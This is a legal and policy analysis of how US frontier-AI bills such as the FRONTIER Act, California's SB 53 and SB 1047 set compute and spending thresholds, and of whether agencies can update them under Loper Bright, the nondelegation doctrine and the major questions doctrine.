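The revenue and spending thresholds have the same weakness. Inflation is a reason to raise both, but falling training costs are a reason to lower the spending threshold, which the Under Secretary could not do. A developer must meet both thresholds to count as large, so a startup that had spent $5 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would not qualify. It would have to report on its frontier models but would not need a risk framework or an audit, and only Congress could change that.

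Congress used a similar design for the 2,000 MTOPS export threshold, which the President could raise. A power to raise the threshold suited export controls better, because the main danger there was a limit that covered machines anyone could buy. An AI threshold may also need lowering. Because the bill only allows increases, developers can be certain that no agency will extend the law to smaller models, but the public bears the risk if 10^26 turns out to be too high.

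### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act draft on June 4 to collect comments before formally introducing it (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed seven weeks later, is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The sponsors changed their approach to updating between the two.

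The June draft also used 10^26 operations, with revenue tests of $50 million for a frontier developer and $500 million for a large one. It gave no official the power to change these figures. From January 1, 2028, the director of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have sent Congress yearly recommendations for updating the definitions. The director would have had to consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and to consider thresholds in international guidance and how easily a company could tell whether the law applied to it.

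The draft gave the Secretary of Commerce a general power to issue regulations "necessary to carry out" its transparency section, including regulations on "thresholds" for assessing catastrophic risk. A Secretary who tried to use that power to change the compute figure of 10^26 would almost certainly have failed. In context, those thresholds are the levels of risk that developers must identify in their own frameworks, and the compute figure is in a separate section of definitions. The draft's specific instruction to recommend new definitions to Congress also implies that the executive may not adopt them alone. The Secretary's reading might have had a slightly better chance under *Chevron*, but still not a good one.

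The draft's expiration date may have been its real means of updating the thresholds. The transparency section and the power to issue regulations under it would have ended three years after enactment, forcing Congress to reconsider the thresholds or let the whole scheme lapse. Congress could then have lowered the compute figure to cover the model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations. The FRONTIER Act has no such deadline for the thresholds, so an outdated figure could remain in force indefinitely.

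### Leaving the change to Congress, or the number to the agency

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which used a slower version of the same advisory approach. The Commerce Department would have recommended changes to the bill's definitions every two years. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. Such recommendations are nearly immune from litigation because they change nobody's legal duties, so a court ordinarily has nothing to review. They also have no effect unless Congress chooses to act on them.

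The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing program. The department could propose a new definition of these systems, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Since a joint resolution must pass both houses and go to the President, as a bill does, Congress itself would be setting the new threshold. A developer could not argue that the department had exceeded its power by adopting it, although courts would still interpret any unclear words.

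Under this design, the department could propose a threshold of 10^27 one year and 2 × 10^25 the next, and either would be lawful once Congress approved it. Getting that approval would be difficult. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, most major federal rules take effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill reverses that default, so the old threshold would stay if Congress did nothing. The design therefore loses nearly all the speed of agency updating but gains legal certainty.

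The AI Incident Reporting Act would instead have the agency set the thresholds from the start, so the agency could choose a figure low enough to cover the model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations. An agency with power to make a rule can generally amend it, so it could also raise or lower the figure later unless the statute prevented this. It would have to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it.

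This flexibility carries more legal risk than the FRONTIER Act's power to increase the threshold. Because Congress would set no initial number, a developer could challenge the first threshold as well as every revision, arguing that the figure exceeded the authority Congress granted. The agency's best protection would be wording that expressly directed it to set a threshold and gave criteria for doing so. If the statute only required the agency to collect reports on AI incidents, the agency would have to rely on an implied delegation. Developers would also have no threshold to comply with until the agency finished its first rule.

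### California's annual reassessment

California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess new developments and recommend whether to update the law's main definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The June federal draft followed this approach closely, down to the instruction that definitions should reflect "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards."

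If California later let the department change the threshold on its own, *Loper Bright* would not govern a challenge in state court. The Supreme Court based that decision on the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to federal agencies. State courts apply state law to decide how much to defer to state agencies. They may find the Supreme Court's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. Some states had already abandoned deference before *Loper Bright* was decided in 2024.

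California courts follow their own rule, from *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Like courts applying *Skidmore*, they give an agency's interpretation of a statute only as much weight as the circumstances justify. They defer more when the legislature has delegated power to make rules, asking whether a rule is within that power and reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. A California agency would therefore also be best off with an express power to change the threshold. The FRONTIER Act could make this question irrelevant, since the Office of Rep. Trahan lists SB 53 among the state laws its preemption clause targets.

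## Proposed drafting fixes and the limits they meet

People who want agencies to keep thresholds current and people who want agencies to do less agree on which words grant power. Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri, who wants agencies to do less, chaired a working group of twenty Republican senators formed after *Loper Bright*. His *Post-Chevron Working Group Report* (2025), which gives only his own views, includes a drafting guide that tells congressional staff to avoid "as defined by the Secretary," "appropriate," "reasonable" and "necessary" because each gives an agency discretion. He also concedes that courts will respect an express delegation. Since he would rather they did not, his concession is good evidence that the simplest fix, delegating expressly, works.

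Before the ruling, Bullock proposed a law authorizing the Commerce Department to exercise discretion in defining "frontier model." Bullock called such language uncontroversial because both conservative and liberal judges accept that Congress may let an agency choose among policies.

Legislators are less united. Schmitt wants Congress to write the numbers, dates and trade-offs into the statute. His model is a Clean Air Act provision on coke ovens, which allows leaks from no more than 8 percent of the doors and 1 percent of the lids. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would meet his standard, and nobody could challenge it as agency overreach. But only Congress could correct it, which is a bigger drawback for AI than for coke ovens.

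### Telling courts to defer

Bullock also suggested restoring *Chevron* on a small scale, with individual laws directing courts to accept a named agency's reasonable interpretations of named provisions. This would help with unforeseen ambiguities, which an express power to change a number does not cover.

Counting training compute involves many questions of interpretation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) asks whether a developer must count operations twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether all the computation used to run a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release. Under a deference clause, courts would accept the agency's answers if they were reasonable.

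Drafters have few existing laws to copy if they want to tell courts to defer to an agency. Schmitt found such provisions only in a few sections of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. One refers to "the deference that a court affords," wording that depends on courts already deferring for some other reason. After *Loper Bright*, a new law would have to explicitly require courts to defer.

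Congress probably can enact a deference clause, because the *Loper Bright* majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, and a later statute can depart from that Act. But Justice Thomas wrote separately that *Chevron* deference also violated the constitutional separation of powers, so a deference clause would invite a test case. The clause would also be hard to pass. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed writing *Chevron* into the Administrative Procedure Act, while Schmitt has a bill to abolish judicial deference to agencies. Drafters could get most of the benefit with less risk by expressly authorizing the agency to make rules on how to count operations.

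### Too narrow or too broad

Deciding how much power to delegate is harder. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical law that requires licenses for frontier models and lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, define and update the "technical conditions" that make a model count as one. The bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then developers find a new kind of system that reaches leading capabilities with little training compute, and the bureau adds a capability test to cover it.

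The broader power over technical conditions seems to allow this, while a power to change only the compute figure would not. But the broader the power, the easier it is for a developer to argue that Congress delegated too much authority or never clearly meant to allow this use.

Developers have already weakened the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performs better when it uses more compute to work through a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the threshold in California's SB 1047.

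### The nondelegation doctrine

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its legislative power to an agency. It may give an agency discretion if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle," meaning that it makes clear the policy to pursue and the limits of the agency's power. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. One let the President ban certain oil shipments without specifying when or why. The other let him approve codes of conduct for whole industries.

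For several years a stricter nondelegation test looked possible. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that Congress must make the policy decisions itself and leave agencies only the details. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas joined him, and Justices Alito and Kavanaugh separately showed interest in reconsidering the doctrine.

The Court kept the old test in June 2025, in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. The case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications carriers pay a share of their revenue into the fund, and the commission sets that share every quarter; it was 25.2 percent in early 2022. The statute sets no maximum and requires only that contributions be "sufficient." Justice Kagan, writing for six justices including Roberts and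 Kavanaugh, held that this word sets both a floor and a ceiling, because the statute also specifies whom the program serves and what kinds of service it may fund.

The challengers had argued that Congress must at least set a numeric limit when an agency raises money. Kagan answered that a law letting the commission collect up to $5 trillion would meet that requirement without constraining the commission. By the same reasoning, an AI statute does not need minimum and maximum compute figures to be constitutional, and a very wide range would not make a law constitutional if it gave the agency no other guidance.

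The ruling also supports letting agencies update thresholds. The statute describes universal service as an "evolving level" of service that the commission sets periodically as technology advances. Kagan found this acceptable, and nearly inevitable, because the commission must apply the same criteria as services change, funding only those that are essential, affordable and widely used. An AI statute could follow this pattern by specifying the danger it addresses, such as help with making biological weapons, and letting the agency change the technical test for it.

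A power to define "frontier model" without any criteria would be less secure, though it would probably survive. *Legal Considerations* notes that Congress must give more guidance as the power it delegates grows, from almost none for a minor technical term to "substantial guidance" for rules that affect the national economy. Courts can also find guidance in a law's general purpose. In the overtime case, Elrod held that the labor act's aim of ending harmful working conditions was enough by itself, while admitting that the guidance was not straightforward. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax."

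A court is more likely to narrow a broad power than to strike it down. Kagan repeated the rule that judges should, where possible, read a statute in a way that makes it constitutional. A judge with constitutional doubts about the licensing law could read "technical conditions" to mean only inputs such as compute, which would leave the bureau with the narrow power Congress had tried to avoid.

### The major questions doctrine

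The major questions doctrine gives judges another reason to read an agency's power narrowly. An agency that claims authority of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress, and a plausible reading of vague words is not enough. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine's name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

Elrod listed three triggers, any of which is enough. The matter has great political significance, the agency would regulate a large part of the economy or force billions of dollars in private spending, or the agency would intrude on an area that belongs to state law. She found none of them in the overtime rule, which would cost employers $472 million in its first year. The student loan plan that the Supreme Court rejected in 2023 was about 900 times larger.

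| Case | Government action | Amount cited | Doctrine applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mayfield* (2024) | Higher salary minimum for the overtime exemption | $472 million in the first year | No |
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Pandemic ban on evictions | nearly $50 billion | Yes |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Student loan cancellation | $430 billion | Yes |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Shift of power generation away from coal | $1 trillion by 2040 | Yes |
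| *Learning Resources* (2026) | Tariffs under an emergency powers act | $4 trillion in deficit reduction | By three of the six justices in the majority |

No court has said how large a rule's economic effect must be to raise a major question, and these cases leave a wide gap between $472 million and $50 billion. Mayfield wanted the court to consider the most expensive rule the department could have issued under its theory, but Elrod considered only the rule it issued. Under that approach, changing a threshold for safety reports would probably not raise a major question, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. A licensing rule might raise one if it could keep those companies' products off the market.

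*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the tariff case decided in February 2026, left the strength of the major questions doctrine uncertain. Six justices held that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not include a power to tax them. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine, while Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) says that the majority "fractured sharply" on this point. The Court's earlier rulings on the doctrine still bind lower courts.

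Roberts's part of the opinion helps drafters because it describes what a clear delegation looks like. When Congress has let Presidents impose tariffs, it has used words such as "duty," capped rates at 15 or 50 percent, set time limits such as 150 days, and required investigations or hearings first. Roberts also counted it against the government that no President had used the emergency act to impose tariffs in the half century since it was enacted.

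That last point could hurt the bureau in the licensing example. A developer would argue that the bureau had discovered a power to regulate by capability after ten years of regulating by compute. The bureau would reply that it had been defining technical conditions all along, much as the Labor Department had set salary minimums since 1938. *Legal Considerations* warns that a court inclined against regulation might side with the developer. Congress could prevent most of this dispute by naming capability tests alongside compute in the statute. The bureau could also include such a test in its first rule so that the power would not look new later.

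### A default number and limits on changing it

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) identify three obstacles to agency updates in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to a panel advising the state on AI policy. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear agency overreach, and agencies may lack the knowledge to update well. They recommend reviews at fixed intervals, a set procedure, and a purpose clause that limits what an update may do. One of their examples would let an agency extend coverage only to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm. Another would have the agency exclude models that it confidently believes pose little or no risk.

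They do not propose a default number, but the final draft of SB 1047 shows how one could work. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations and let a state agency replace that figure from January 2027, with the original staying in force until the agency acted. (Arnold and Bernardo write that the draft had no updating beyond an inflation adjustment, but the text quoted in *Legal Considerations* gives the agency this power.) With a default, developers know the rule from the first day. Congress could also provide that the default returns if a court strikes down a revision.

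This combination holds up best against both doctrines. The purpose clause supplies an intelligible principle, and the fixed procedure and limits resemble those in the tariff laws that Roberts approved. But judges will interpret every limit for themselves, so a developer could sue over whether a new model increases risk "materially." SB 1047 let the agency change the compute figures but not the $100 million cost requirement, so the agency could never have covered a dangerous model that cost less. A limit based on risk would let the agency adopt a new kind of test.

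### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of the problem by regulating companies instead of individual models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. It would also cover a large developer's small models, like o1-mini, and risks that do not come from any one model, such as poor protection of trade secrets.

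Companies might split their spending among affiliates to stay below a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few companies. But if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, the threshold would miss the small developers who build them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good solution to this.

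Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They argue that compute thresholds are clear and hard to evade, and that models trained with more compute still tend to do better when given the same amount of compute to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law can combine the two kinds of threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does.

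A spending threshold would reduce how often an agency has to use its delegated power, but the statute would still have to grant that power expressly. The sample text counts spending on models meant to show reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition." Someone must decide which projects fit that description and whether a chip bought for several purposes counts. Courts would settle such questions unless Congress gave an agency the power to do so.

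### Faster rulemaking

None of these fixes speeds up notice and comment or White House review, and a final rule normally doesn't take effect for another 30 to 60 days. *Legal Considerations* lists ways to shorten the process. Congress can limit or waive notice and comment for a particular rule, set a deadline for the final version, or exempt the rule from White House review. The White House office that does the reviews can also waive them.

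An agency can already skip notice and comment for "good cause," when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. The Bureau of Industry and Security waived the 30-day wait in October 2023 for an interim rule restricting sales of advanced chips to China. But good cause would rarely apply to a scheduled review, because an agency that has known the date for two years would have difficulty claiming an emergency.

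Recent executive orders make a statutory exemption more valuable. According to Schmitt, one order from early 2025 requires agencies to identify ten existing rules to remove for each new one, and another extends White House review to significant rules from independent agencies. An agency lowering a threshold would be subject to both orders unless Congress provided otherwise.

Congress has clear authority to speed up rulemaking, so this fix carries little constitutional risk. But skipping public comments makes it harder for an agency to find mistakes before a judge does and leaves it with less evidence to defend its threshold. Congress could let an agency change a threshold immediately for a limited time, such as 150 days, and require notice and comment to keep the change. The agency could then respond quickly to a dangerous model without making an untested threshold permanent.

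### Giving reasons for the number

Even if Congress drafts an agency's power perfectly, the agency must explain the number it picks to meet the "reasoned decisionmaking" requirement, which does not apply to Congress. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, no research shows that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to be catastrophic. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. A legislature may choose a number on that basis, but an agency that changed it to 3 × 10^25 with no better explanation would probably lose in court.

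The agency would need test results for models on both sides of the proposed line, along with estimates of how much algorithms had improved and what the change would cost developers. It would also need people who can judge that evidence, but Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a "dearth of technical expertise" in government. Arnold and Bernardo therefore want the law to name a competent agency, specify the data it must consider, and give it enough staff to act both during and between scheduled reviews.

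Most proposals would collect this evidence unevenly. If only developers above the threshold must report, the agency learns which covered models are harmless, which helps it justify raising the threshold. To justify lowering it, the agency would need to know about dangerous models below the threshold, and it learns much less about those. Arnold and Bernardo's suggestion of tiered duties could correct this by requiring smaller developers to file some basic reports without having to run the full set of safety tests.
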